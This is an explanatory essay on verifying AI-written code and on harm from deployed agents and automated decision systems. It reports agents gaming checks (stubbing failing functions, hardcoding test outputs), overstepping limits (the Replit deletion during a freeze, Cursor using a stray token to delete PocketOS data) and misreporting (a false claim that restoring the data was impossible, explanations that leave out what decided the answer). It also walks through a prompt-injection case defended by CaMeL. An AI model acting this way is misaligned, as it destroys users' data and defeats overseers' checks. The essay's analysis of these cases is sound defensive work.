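Compiling a program is the check that takes the least effort. A compiler translates source code into a form that a machine can run, and it rejects programs that break the language's grammar or, in typed languages, its type rules. It also reports where the error is, so a model can fix it and try again.

AutoBe, an open-source tool that generates the server side of web applications, relies heavily on this kind of feedback. According to *Function Calling Harness*, a page by the makers of typia, the library that AutoBe uses, the model fills in a syntax tree, a record of the program's structure, and never writes code as text. For example, the condition `amount <= 50` becomes an entry with an operator, a left side and a right side. Software repairs broken JSON, converts values such as `"42"` to numbers, and marks any remaining errors beside the fields where they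 occur. The model then corrects those fields, usually within one or two retries, and a compiler turns the finished tree into code.

With one Qwen model, only 6.75% of first attempts at these records fitted the schema. Typia reports that after the repairs and retries, 100% of AutoBe's output from this model and three others compiles. These are the project's own figures, and the 6.75% is the share of valid records, not of working programs. AutoBe also shows that typed output doesn't have to be narrow, since its schema has more than 30 kinds of expression, including function calls, which the model can nest without limit.

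A program that compiles can still do the wrong thing. Writing `max` instead of `min` in `refund(min(amount, 50))` makes $50 the minimum refund instead of the maximum, and both versions compile because each function takes two numbers and returns one. A model can also get code to compile without fixing it. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) reports that Claude, when asked to get a large translated program to compile, replaced the functions that had errors with stubs that compile but don't do the job.

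More precise types catch more mistakes. If dollars and cents are separate types, the compiler rejects a script that refunds $2,000 for a $20 charge by treating 2,000 cents as 2,000 dollars. Imperial College London's *The Specification Spectrum* describes refinement types, which attach a condition to a type, such as requiring an integer to be greater than zero. The developer still has to think of each condition.

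### Programs that pass their tests and are still wrong

A test runs the program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. Much of the evidence on how well testing works comes from SWE-bench, a benchmark in which a model must fix reported problems in real open-source projects. Its most widely used version, SWE-bench Verified, has 500 problems. The benchmark checks each fix, or patch, by running the test files that changed when a programmer originally solved the problem. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) points out that those files may not cover everything a different patch might break.

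*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) strengthened the tests for half of the 500 problems. A language model wrote tests for code that the original tests never ran. It also wrote incorrect patches that passed the tests, then added tests to reject them. The 30 leading systems had produced 11,041 patches that passed the original tests, and the new tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of them. The top system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped to fifth place. An earlier project, UTBoost, had strengthened the tests for only ten of these problems.

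In one problem, a program had to pass a database password to another program, which accepts only text. The original test used the password "secret", which is already text. Twenty-five patches did not convert the password to text. They passed this test but would fail if the password were stored as a number.

A language model wrote the new tests, so they may have rejected some correct patches. Yu and colleagues tried to prevent this by removing requirements that fitted only the original programmer's solution. The benchmark's own tests can also reject correct patches. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* warns that tests written for one specific change can be too strict for other valid solutions.

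The people who maintain a project may also reject code that passes its tests. *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), from METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, found that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI agents' patches that passed the tests, even after adjusting for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions. Maintainers can reject a patch for reasons other than wrong behaviour, and the agents had no chance to respond to comments. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, so current ones may do better.

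#### Code fitted to the tests

An agent that can see the tests may write code that does little more than pass them. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 large tasks, from a JSON parser to an operating-system kernel, each with a written description and visible tests that covered one feature at a time. Hidden tests combined the same features, as real users would, without adding requirements. In the database task, for example, the visible tests checked joining tables and grouping rows separately, while a hidden test did both in one query.

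Every model passed nearly all the visible tests, but scores on the hidden tests varied widely. Claude Code scored 43 to 48 points lower on the hidden tests. The largest gap in any run was 21 points on tasks that take under 10,000 lines of code, and 100 points on tasks above 25,000 lines. The gap at the 90th percentile grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in code size, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation. Stronger models had smaller gaps, and giving agents more attempts didn't reliably close the gaps.

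One agent's "compiler" was really a 2,900-line table that matched the test programs to stored results. This is plainly cheating, but Zhao and colleagues count the entire gap as reward hacking (exploiting the measure of success instead of doing the task). An agent that honestly tried to make the features work together and failed would have the same gap. Both cases are equally bad for the developer. A refund script might pass one test on partial refunds and another on foreign currency, then fail on a partial refund in euros.

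### When an older program sets the standard

Tests are much more informative when they cover years of accumulated behaviour. Bun, which runs JavaScript programs outside a web browser, consisted of 535,496 lines in a language called Zig. In May 2026, Sumner, Bun's creator, used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to translate it into Rust in 11 days. Up to 64 copies of the model worked at once, at a cost of about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner estimates that the job would have taken three engineers a year. (Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns both Bun and Claude.)

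The existing tests for Bun were in TypeScript, so they could run against either version. As Willison notes, this let them serve as a conformance suite, a set of tests that any version of a program must pass. On Linux there were 60,624 tests, which made nearly 1.4 million checks. In the first full run, 972 test files had failures, and two days later 23 still did. Sumner merged the new version after every test passed on all six platforms, and confirmed that none had been skipped or deleted. Separate copies of Claude also reviewed each change, with instructions to assume that the code was wrong.

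Even so, 19 known errors got through, though all have since been fixed. Several came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. Zig always runs the argument of an `assert` check, but Rust removes `debug_assert!`, the equivalent that Claude chose, from the version that users receive. One such check contained a call that added a file to a list, so the feature worked in debugging builds and failed in released ones.

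The translation also added a check, because Rust's compiler rejects many memory errors that Zig's accepts, such as using memory after the program has released it. This was the main reason for switching languages. About 4% of the new code sits in blocks marked "unsafe", where the compiler can't check for all of these errors. By July, the new version had fixed 128 bugs from the old one.

Some hobbyists who use AI to rebuild the source code of commercial video games apply an even stricter test. They compile the rebuilt source and compare the result with the original game byte by byte. If the two match, they are the same program. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* (October 2026) gives this kind of automatic comparison as the reason the work suits AI agents. A match doesn't show that the rebuilt source is readable, and the rebuilt game keeps all of the original's bugs.

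In both cases the new program was supposed to do what the older one already did. A company that wants software for a new refund policy has no older program to compare it with.

### Proofs of generated programs

Unlike testing, formal verification covers every possible input. The programmer writes a specification in a formal language, and a tool checks a proof that the program meets it. Rice's theorem rules out a general method for deciding whether any given program meets such a specification, but the model has to prove only its own program correct.

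Most of this research uses Dafny, Verus or Lean. Dafny's verifier translates a program and its specification into logical formulas and passes them to an automatic solver. Verus does the same for Rust programs. In both, the model often has to add hints, such as a condition that stays true on every pass through a loop. In Lean, the model writes out the proof, and a small program called the kernel checks every step.

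*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) was the first large comparison of the three. Nine models received formal specifications and had to write both the program and the proof, usually with five attempts. The table also includes later results from *AxDafny* (2026), *KVerus* (2026) and two studies of Lean: *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) and *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026).

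| Language and date | Task | Success | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny, September 2025 | Write program and proof | 67.5% for the best model, 82% for all nine together | Bursuc and colleagues |
| Dafny, June 2026 | Add proof hints to existing programs | 92.7% | *AxDafny* |
| Verus, September 2025 | Write program and proof | 30.9% for the best model, 44% together | Bursuc and colleagues |
| Verus, May 2026 | Prove code in large existing projects | 51.0% | *KVerus* |
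| Lean, September 2025 | Write program and proof | 17.9% for the best model, 27% together | Bursuc and colleagues |
| Lean, August 2026 | Write and prove a whole project | 27 of 43 projects | Ye and colleagues |
| Lean, October 2026 | Settle the 189 tasks in VERINA | 100% | Ganguly and colleagues |
| Lean, October 2026 | Prove statements about translated Rust programs | 52.7% | Ganguly and colleagues |

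The tasks differ too much to rank the languages, but scores on individual tests have clearly risen. The best result on the Dafny hint-writing test was 68% in June 2024. A single model reached 89% in 2025, and *AxDafny* later reached 92.7%. On VERINA, a set of short programming tasks in Lean, the best result in the benchmark's original 2025 paper was 4.9%, with one attempt per task. Ganguly and colleagues list 84.7% for a system that the company Harmonic announced later that year. By October 2026, their own prover, built around Claude Fable 5, had either proved or disproved the required statement in every task.

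Feedback from the checker seems to account for much of this gain. *Eureka* (2026) reports that general-purpose models proved 10.6% to 19.6% of the VERINA benchmark when allowed 128 separate attempts. Agents that revised their proofs in response to Lean's messages each proved at least 84.7%, though some also used newer models. Ordinary coding agents may not need special tools for such proofs. In *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026), they solved 93 to 100 of 100 Lean verification tasks without special tools.

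Larger and more realistic programs remain harder to verify. In *Vero*, the best agent, which used GPT-5.5, proved 87.3% of the individual specifications but completed only 27 of the 43 projects in the 90 minutes allowed. The specifications it missed tended to depend on facts about the project as a whole. Ganguly and colleagues translated real Rust code into Lean, so proofs had to handle details such as numbers that grow too large for their storage. Within 30 minutes per statement, their prover proved 84.1% of statements about edge cases but only 31.0% of explicit contracts.

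A proof also covers only the properties in the specification, and speed is seldom one of them. *AxDafny* verified solutions to 52 medium-difficulty competition problems, translated them into Python and ran the competition's tests. Six solutions passed, 44 ran out of time and two ran out of memory. Ye and colleagues found five cases in which an agent replaced an efficient algorithm with a simpler one that was easier to prove correct.

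Checking is easier in mathematics because the specification is often short and long established. Fortnow reported on the blog Computational Complexity that the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis came with a Lean proof. Readers can rely on that proof without trusting the AI that wrote it, as long as they trust Lean's kernel and check that the formal statement describes the right problem and the right limit on running time. Complexity theorists agreed on those definitions decades ago, but there is no such agreement on, for example, what counts as a valid refund.

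### A valid proof of a wrong program

Suppose a developer asks for a function that sorts a list of numbers, and specifies in Dafny that the output must be in order:

```
method Sort(input: seq<int>) returns (output: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j ::
    0 <= i < j < |output| ==> output[i] <= output[j]
{
  output := [];
}
```

The `ensures` clause is a postcondition, a statement that must be true whenever the function finishes. Here it requires that, for any two positions in the output, the earlier number is no larger than the later one. The bars mean "length of". The program ignores its input and returns an empty list.

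To verify the program, Dafny has to show that no pair of positions breaks the rule. An empty list has no pairs of positions, so the proof succeeds for every input. The proof is valid and the verifier worked correctly, but the developer forgot to require that the output contain the same numbers as the input.

Obvious repairs leave other gaps. The table shows what a wrong program could still return for the list [3, 1, 3]:

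| What the specification requires | A wrong program that meets it | Result for [3, 1, 3] |
|---|---|---|
| Order | Return an empty list | [] |
| Order and the same length | Return only zeros | [0, 0, 0] |
| Order, the same length and the same distinct values | Drop the repeats, then fill up with the smallest value | [1, 1, 3] |
| Order and the same values, each equally often | None | [1, 3, 3] |

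The last version needs one more line, `ensures multiset(output) == multiset(input)`. If the input is a list of whole numbers, only one output then satisfies the specification, so any verified program returns the right list. But if the function sorts payment records by amount, two $20 charges may still come out in either order, and a script that refunds the second could refund the wrong one. And if the developer wanted the largest amount first, a program that puts the smallest first would still pass verification.

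The same omission appears in published advice. Imperial College London recommends property-based testing, in which software generates thousands of random inputs and checks that the outputs follow a general rule. Its example for sorting checks only that each number is no larger than the next, so a function that always returns an empty list would pass. The same page shows two ordinary tests, either of which would catch this mistake. One checks that [1, 3, 2] becomes [1, 2, 3]. A developer who has a proof should therefore still run a few tests.

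### Getting the specification right

Specifications often have gaps. In *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.7 wrote Dafny programs for a set of short problems, using a published method from 2025. Dafny accepted 99.1% of them, but 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition, possibly because the example in the method's prompt had none. Dafny proved that these programs finish, for instance, but nothing about whether their answers were right.

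Vempaty and colleagues' system requires every program's postcondition to refer to a separately written specification. Of the programs it fully verified, 11.5% still failed hidden tests on one benchmark and 14.8% on another. They caution that faults in translation or in the tests could explain some of these failures. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a small sample of successful solutions by hand and judged about 9% of the specifications too weak and another 15% poor translations from other languages.

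Models can write specifications too, but letting them see the code creates a further risk. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) gave models a task description and a faulty program. Most of the resulting specifications did not let the faulty program pass. Among those that did, more than half (82% for GPT-5.5) described what the program did instead of what it should do. A developer can reduce this risk by having one model write the specification from the requirements alone and another write the program.

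A model can also leave gaps in the proof itself. In Verus, an `assume` statement makes the verifier accept a claim without proof. According to *Fewer Assumptions by Design* (2026), such statements can hide a weakened specification while Verus still reports the program as verified. Software can search for them, and several of the benchmarks reject any proof that contains one.

A missing requirement is harder to detect, and verifiers don't catch it. *Spec-Harness* (2026) notes that a verifier accepts the specification `ensures true`, which every output satisfies. One remedy is to test the specification on outputs known to be wrong. If a developer pairs the input [3, 1, 3] with the output [], the specification that requires only sorted order accepts the pair, which shows that a requirement is missing. Vempaty and colleagues ran checks of this kind on 1,316 programs that had been verified and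 had passed the hidden tests. Only 535 of those programs had specifications that also passed these checks.

*Vero* looks for a different fault by letting agents submit proofs that no program could meet a specification. During the benchmark's construction, these proofs exposed errors that human reviewers had missed. They can't reveal a specification that is too weak, because some program can meet it.

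Researchers at Imperial College London argue that for a messy real application, a complete specification can be longer and harder to write than the program. Verification therefore moves much of the difficulty from the code to the specification. It can still be worthwhile when the rules are simple. "Never refund more than the customer paid", "never refund the same charge twice" and "pay only to the original card" are short rules that a manager can read and a developer can state formally. A model can then write a thousand lines of code and prove that they obey all three. But nobody has a formal definition for "refund the customers who want a refund", so the company has to measure how accurately Jev or a generated script makes that judgement on real messages.

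## Harm in deployed systems and whether narrow models are safer

A model can sometimes prove that a refund script never pays out more than the customer paid, but coding agents seldom prove that their commands are safe. A coding agent is a model that writes a command, reads the result after a computer runs it, and then writes the next command. Often nobody reviews the commands before they run, and one mistake on a live system can destroy a company's data. Narrow decisions have also done serious harm, which in the best-known case continued for almost two years.

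### Commands that deleted live data

In July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. According to Fortune (2025), the agent did this during a freeze on changes, despite explicit instructions to wait for human approval. Jason Lemkin, the entrepreneur testing it, learned of the deletion from the agent's messages. The agent also wrote that restoring an earlier version wouldn't work. This was wrong, and Lemkin recovered the data by hand.

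Nothing had enforced the freeze, so an agent doing development work could still change the live production database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called this unacceptable and said it should never be possible. Replit then began automatically separating development databases from production ones, improved its tools for restoring data, and started work on a mode in which the agent can only plan.

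The best-documented case of 2026 involved PocketOS, which makes software for running car-rental businesses. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* reports that on 24 April the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database and its backups with a single command. According to the AI Incident Database's *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026), the agent was working in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It searched the code, found an access token in an unrelated file, and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the database. Afterwards it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging.

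The crisis lasted 30 hours. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and started to rebuild its bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the whole database. Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that customers who deleted a volume in Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but deletions made through the API, the interface that programs use, took effect immediately.

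Another Railway customer's volume had already disappeared on 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion. When the customer asked for help in the support thread *Postgress volume lost*, an employee replied that API deletions were immediate and permanent, as the documentation stated. On 1 May, Railway (2026) announced that customers now had 48 hours to undo API deletions too.

The request that deleted the PocketOS data was a typed call with one valid operation, `volumeDelete`, and one valid argument, the volume's identifier. The agent's generality contributed to the harm earlier by letting it search through files, pick up a token meant for another job, and send a request that nobody had offered it as an option. A model that could only choose among three staging actions could not have made that call, but a typed model could have chosen `volumeDelete` just as quickly if a developer had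 put it on the list.

In September, *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that an agent running in Claude Code had deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. In October, an agent reportedly deleted the final cut of an entire season of a Swedish reality competition (Landymore, 2026, *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*). *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* (Tom's Hardware) adds that the agent had access to the production server.

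Slow damage is easier to miss than a large deletion, which usually becomes obvious soon because something stops working. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) describes a coding session in which an assistant removed 3,421 lines of working code over eight hours and added 555 lines that didn't work.

### A fraud finding that was usually wrong

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency introduced MiDAS, a computer system whose tasks included looking for benefit fraud. The system compared claims with employers' records and sent claimants a questionnaire when the two didn't match. One question asked whether the claimant had intentionally provided false information. Many people never saw the questionnaire, because the agency had sent it to online accounts they no longer used. If a claimant didn't reply within ten days, MiDAS recorded a finding of fraud.

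The comparison with employers' records was also faulty. MiDAS could spread a person's earnings evenly over a quarter, so someone who lost a job in the first month and claimed benefits in the third appeared to be earning wages while claiming.

Each finding was a yes or no, and a yes could bring a penalty of four times the disputed benefits. The state collected the money from wages and tax refunds. By August 2015, MiDAS had made about 40,000 findings of fraud, roughly 60 a day, with no human involvement. The agency later reviewed them and found that 85% were wrong. Staff had taken some part in about 22,600 other findings, and 44% of those were wrong. The state refunded about $21 million and agreed in 2022 to pay a further $20 million to settle a lawsuit.

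MiDAS shows how much harm a well-formed wrong answer can do when other software acts on it automatically, although its error rate can't be used to estimate Jev's because MiDAS was conventional software that followed rules written by people. It gave no probability, so the agency couldn't hold back doubtful cases, and the system put no limit on the number of people it could penalise. The agency also got little feedback, because people who had never received the questionnaire couldn't object to it, and MiDAS treated their lack of reply as evidence of guilt.

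A calibrated model might have helped. If it had given these cases a 15% probability of fraud, a sensible threshold would have stopped nearly all of them. But to check the calibration, the agency would have had to investigate a sample of cases properly, and doing that in the first month would have revealed the problem with MiDAS anyway.

### Why incident counts can't settle the comparison

These cases show what can go wrong but not how often. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) collects 487 events involving AI agents that became public between 2022 and early September 2026. In 92 of them, the system failed without any attacker, and 87 of those failures did real harm. There is no public count of the runs that went well, so the rate of these harmful failures is unknown. It would be about one in 115,000 if the 87 came from ten million runs, or one in 115 million if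 they came from ten billion.

Kumar and colleagues warn against reading any of their percentages as failure rates. In the main part of their collection, 54% of the events with fully autonomous systems involved actual harm, compared with 8% for assistants. Much of this difference may come from how events become public, so it may be weaker evidence against autonomy than it appears. Security researchers often report a weakness before it harms anyone, while the owner of a deleted database reports harm that has already happened. The collection has far more reports of the second kind for autonomous systems.

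The registry also excludes conventional classifiers that decide eligibility, so it would not include MiDAS. A count of agent incidents therefore can't show that typed decisions are safer. Individual wrong decisions are also less likely to make the news. A company notices when its database is gone, but an applicant with a wrong score may never learn that a model scored them.

Collections of incident reports also tend to overrepresent serious harm. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* classified 326 of 547 incidents with coding assistants as high or critical in severity, and 31.1% involved data loss. It concludes that autonomous agents rarely fail safely, but that doesn't follow from reported incidents, because few people file a report when an assistant's script crashes and they just run it again.

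Controlled tests can measure how often agents misbehave, because the researchers know how many runs each agent made. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), agents modified unrelated files in up to 21.5% of runs on file-management tasks. On system tasks, they made changes to the environment that the task did not call for, such as installing software, in up to 53% of runs. A milder violation, leaving behind test or draft files that nobody had requested, occurred in up to 79% of runs on system tasks. The agents often appeared to complete the task, so a test that checked only the result would have missed these violations.

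Records of ordinary use would be better still because, unlike a list of accidents, they can include uneventful sessions. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites an analysis by Tang and colleagues of 20,574 real coding sessions. To compare the two kinds of model, researchers would also need a sample of typed decisions from real companies, and somebody would have to work out the right answers afterwards.

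### Sandboxes, permissions and allow-lists

Developers can limit the damage any model can do without waiting for these figures. They usually do this with sandboxes, permissions and allow-lists, all of which rely on software outside the model to enforce the limit.

A sandbox is an environment in which a program can read only certain files and make only certain network connections. The operating system or a virtual machine enforces these limits, whatever the program contains. Even if a refund script contains an endless loop or a hostile instruction, it can't read files outside the sandbox.

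A sandbox around a coding agent's project can block some harm to files outside the project, but it doesn't protect the project's own files, which the agent needs permission to change. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 207 incidents and exploits in which agents damaged or leaked files. In 42% of them, the harm reached outside the project, for instance to system files or passwords, and a sandbox could have blocked much of that. However, developers have reasons to open up a sandbox, since programs read settings from elsewhere on the machine and installers write to shared folders.

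Permissions determine what a request can do once it reaches another service. Railway offers tokens for an entire account, one workspace, or one project, and a project token can cover a single environment. The PocketOS token covered the whole account, although its owner had created it only to manage web addresses. The report in the AI Incident Database blames Railway for not offering narrower tokens. Abdelwahab replies that Railway did offer a token with the right scope, but admits that its design made the broadest one the easiest to choose.

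An allow-list permits only the actions named on it, so it is only as safe as the most harmful of those actions and the checks around that action. Railway's connection for outside agents has a predefined set of tools, and Abdelwahab overstates the protection this gives by writing that an agent therefore can't go rogue. Railway's own assistant also has a fixed set of tools, and it is supposed to hold every destructive change for the user's review. But in *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent* (johanstivenrengifo), a customer complained that the assistant, when asked to analyse a connection error, had deleted a database and replaced it with an empty one. This is one unverified complaint, but a fixed list doesn't rule out that kind of failure.

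These controls would have affected the PocketOS deletion differently:

| Control | Effect on the deletion | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A sandbox that limits files | None, if the token was in the project's own code | Damage to the project |
| A list of permitted network addresses | Blocks the request, unless the task needs Railway | Any action that a permitted service accepts |
| A token for web addresses only | Railway refuses the request | Wrong web addresses |
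| Approval by a person | Someone sees the request first | The person approves without reading it |
| A 48-hour undo period | The company reverses the deletion | An outage, and permanent loss if nobody notices in time |

This list leaves out rules in the model's prompt because the agents in both cases already had them. Cursor's instructions prohibited running destructive commands without the user's approval. Neely (2026) argues in *The Perp Walk* that when a company's isolation fails, instructions to behave can't replace a working boundary. The same applies to typed models. A developer can write "only approve refunds under $50" in a question to Jev, but the limit is reliable only if the fixed code compares the amount with 50.

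Developers who limit each action an agent takes also need to limit the total. ServiceNow, a business software company, launched a product in October 2026 that keeps an agent's limits outside the model. *An agent's account of what it did is not a record* (Neely, 2026) describes a demonstration in which an agent could process refunds under $25. If that were the only rule, an agent stuck in a loop could pay the same $18 refund 10,000 times, costing $180,000. The developer also has to cap the number of refunds per order and per day.

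### CaMeL: a program that hostile text can't rewrite

Restricting permissions helps less when the task itself requires dangerous access. A support agent has to read customers' emails and issue refunds, so a prompt injection in an email reaches a model that can spend money.

CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind in 2025, separates the two jobs. One model writes a program but never sees the untrusted text. Another model reads the text but can only return typed values. An interpreter runs the program and enforces rules about where data may go. Suppose an employee asks such a system to refund the duplicate charge in the latest email from a customer called Dana:

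1. The planning model receives the employee's request, but not the email, and writes a program in a restricted form of Python:

```python
email = latest_email("Dana")
order = read_order_number(email)
charge = find_duplicate_charge(order)
refund(charge)
```

2. The interpreter runs the first line and records that the contents of `email` come from an untrusted source.
3. On the second line, the interpreter hands the email to the reading model, which has no tools. The program accepts only an order number in return.
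4. The interpreter keeps track of the source. Because `order` came from the email, it is untrusted too, and so is `charge`.
5. Before the refund, the interpreter checks the company's rule for untrusted values. The rule might require that the order belongs to Dana and that the money goes back to the card that paid. If the check fails, the program stops or asks the employee.

Suppose the email also contains an instruction to send the customer list to a stranger. The planning model never reads that instruction, and the program has no line that sends a list anywhere. The reading model reads it but can't act on it. Hostile text can still change a typed answer, so the reading model might return the wrong order number. With the rule in step 5, the worst result is a refund to Dana for one of Dana's own orders.

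The planner needs a programming language because employees' requests vary too much for a fixed list, while the reader is safer returning typed answers because it handles text from strangers. Jev could do some of the reading. If the program looked up Dana's five most recent orders and offered them as options, Jev could choose one, but it couldn't copy out an order number that wasn't on the list.

The protection prevents some useful work. If the employee asks the system to do whatever Dana's email requests, the planning model can't write the steps because it isn't allowed to read the email. An unprotected agent would read it and carry on, which is convenient, but attackers rely on that behavior. The rules can also block harmless requests, such as Dana asking for a refund to a new card because the old one has expired. And someone has to write the rules, so they can have the same gaps that weaken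 formal specifications.

### The case for small parts

TypeSafe AI presents narrowness as a safety feature in its own right. Its *Manifesto* argues that developers will build on a component only if they can "inspect it, test it, and constrain it piece by piece". Ordinary software is already built this way, from simple parts that people understand well enough to put inside larger ones. A model that only makes decisions could become such a part, while conventional code around it does the exact computation.

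Developers can realistically test and constrain Jev. They can run the fixed code on every permitted combination of answers, and measure Jev's accuracy on real messages for a few cents. Inspecting it is harder. Developers can read the code around Jev, but even with access to the model's weights, nobody could tell why a message scored 0.93. The manifesto's phrase "small, legible primitives" fits the question and the answer, but not the computation between them. Safe parts also don't guarantee a safe whole, since a program can make only valid Jev calls and still loop forever.

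In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues worry more about future agents that pursue their own goals and resist human control than about deleted databases. They propose an alternative called Scientist AI, which would explain and predict but not act. One part would propose theories to account for the data, and another would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. People could use it for research. They could also use it to estimate how likely an agent's proposed action is to cause harm, and block the action if the probability is too high.

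Jev only partly resembles this proposal. It returns probabilities and cannot act by itself. But nothing suggests that it builds explicit theories, and TypeSafe trained it for commercial decisions, not for questions about catastrophic harm. The argument supports keeping prediction separate from action, which a company can do with many models.

A guard of this kind needs very high accuracy, because harmful actions are rare. Suppose an agent takes ten million actions, of which 1,000 are harmful. A guard that catches 98% of the harmful actions misses 20. If it also stops 1% of the harmless ones, it raises about 100,000 false alarms, or about 100 for every harmful action it catches. With that many false alarms, a company will be tempted to raise the threshold for blocking, which would let more harmful actions through. The guard is most useful where false alarms do little harm, for example where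 an alarm only delays a deletion by an hour.

### Narrow parts inside autonomous systems

Critics of the safety case for narrow models point out that companies don't use them on their own. Smith reported, for example, that Microsoft introduced its decision model as a second model that AI agents need. In such a system, the typed model may choose the next step while a general model carries it out. Each answer is a single label, but the resulting steps can involve anything the agent has access to. A faster and cheaper model for routine choices might also make long, unsupervised runs more attractive.

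The type of an answer doesn't determine what happens next, so this objection is correct on that point. But the harm still depends on the surrounding permissions, which developers can restrict, and a component that returns only typed answers can also restrict an agent. In one small test, for example, Rai's selector hid the tools that an attacker wanted, and no attack succeeded. Whether such a component makes an agent safer depends on whether it adds a check to steps the agent would have taken anyway or replaces a person who used to check them.

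#### Many more decisions

Low prices can increase total harm even if accuracy stays the same. Judging a 500-token message with a 50-token question costs about $0.000023 at Jev's price, so a dollar buys about 43,000 judgements. At 98% accuracy, nearly 900 of them would be wrong. A clerk who costs $2 per message would make far fewer mistakes for the same money because the clerk would judge far fewer messages.

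MiDAS took 22 months to make its 40,000 automatic findings. At the limit of 1,200 requests per minute that TypeSafe set in September, Jev could make as many in 34 minutes, for about a dollar if the records were as short as these messages. Jev may well be far more accurate than MiDAS, but the agency would have no time to notice a mistake in the question, such as treating an unanswered form as a confession, before it affected everyone.

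Defenders of cheap decisions can reply that having none may be worse. Nobody had reviewed the 9,081 doubtful product matches at Pricogni before paddo gave them to Jev, so an imperfect review was probably better than none. Because each decision is cheap, a company can also afford to run old cases through the system before launch and use the savings to pay people to examine a random sample. This reply is strongest when the decisions are reversible. It is weaker for penalties, since doing nothing would have left tens of thousands of people in Michigan better off. An agency could deliberately slow such a system by issuing a hundred findings and waiting for the replies and appeals before issuing more.

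#### Pressure to let models act

The writer Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that competition pushes companies towards agents even if tools are safer. A tool gives advice and waits for a person to act on it, while an agent acts immediately. A company that relies on a person to act is slower and pays more for labour, so it loses business to companies that use agents. Gwern also expected agents to become more capable than tools, because they can choose which data to collect, which experiments to run and which calculations are worth doing.

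Jev's popularity shows that narrow models can sell, but it doesn't refute this argument, because a program can act on Jev's output without human review. It can issue the refund as soon as Jev returns 0.93, so the system has the speed that Gwern attributes to agents, although Jev itself never acts. The system avoids the commercial weakness of a tool by removing the human check that made tools seem safe. Its range of actions is still narrower than an agent's, since the program can take only the actions its developer wrote.

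Competition can also improve safety. Replit and Railway changed their products within days of publicly losing customers' data, because their customers could leave. People accused through MiDAS had no other unemployment agency to go to. Market pressure is therefore more likely to improve containment when the harm falls on customers than when it falls on applicants or claimants, for whom legal responsibility matters more. According to Neely, an Australian parliamentary committee recommended in November 2026 that people and companies remain accountable for tasks they hand to AI agents.

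### What disappears with the written reasoning

A typed answer leaves out the written explanation that a language model normally gives for its decision. Neely wrote in September 2026 that this text was the closest thing outsiders had to an audit trail. In Neely's view, giving it up may be reasonable for sorting possible fraud cases, but it is a very different choice where the law entitles people to an explanation. Neely argues that if the large AI companies respond to Jev by adding decision-only modes to their general models, the written evidence will disappear there too.

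Willison is particularly worried about job applications and hopes nobody uses Jev to rank candidates, because a single number could hide many kinds of bias. The employer might be unable to investigate them. Piernot, in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, points out that EU law is becoming clearer about who must explain an automated decision, but that the responsible organisation often lacks the evidence it needs. That problem is hard to avoid when the model is closed and runs on another company's servers.

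How much is lost depends on whether the written reasoning was accurate. Rao (2026), in *Decision models like Jev don't explain their answers*, writes that a model's text often contains the reasoning it used to reach its conclusion. Neely is more careful, and grants that researchers disagree about how much of this text is a justification made up afterwards. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers added hints about the answer to questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint only 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1's did 39% of the time. Both models are old, but the experiment shows that a fluent explanation can leave out what decided the answer.

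The accidents with coding agents give a practical reason for the same doubt. Replit's agent was wrong about whether Lemkin could restore the data. Cursor's agent produced a detailed confession about the PocketOS deletion, but it generated the confession afterwards, in reply to a question, by the same process as any other text. The useful evidence was the request Railway received. In December, Neely argued that an agent's explanation is worth very little in a dispute, and that a company needs separate records of who authorised an action, what limits applied, and what happened.

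A model's written reasoning can help reviewers find faults even when it is unreliable. If a model writes that it rejected an applicant because of a gap for maternity leave, a reviewer can see the problem at once and overturn the decision. If it mentions only qualifications, the reviewer learns little, because the real cause may be missing. An employer that switches to scores alone loses this way of finding faults, but it loses little justified reassurance, because reasoning that looks acceptable is weak evidence that a decision was fair.

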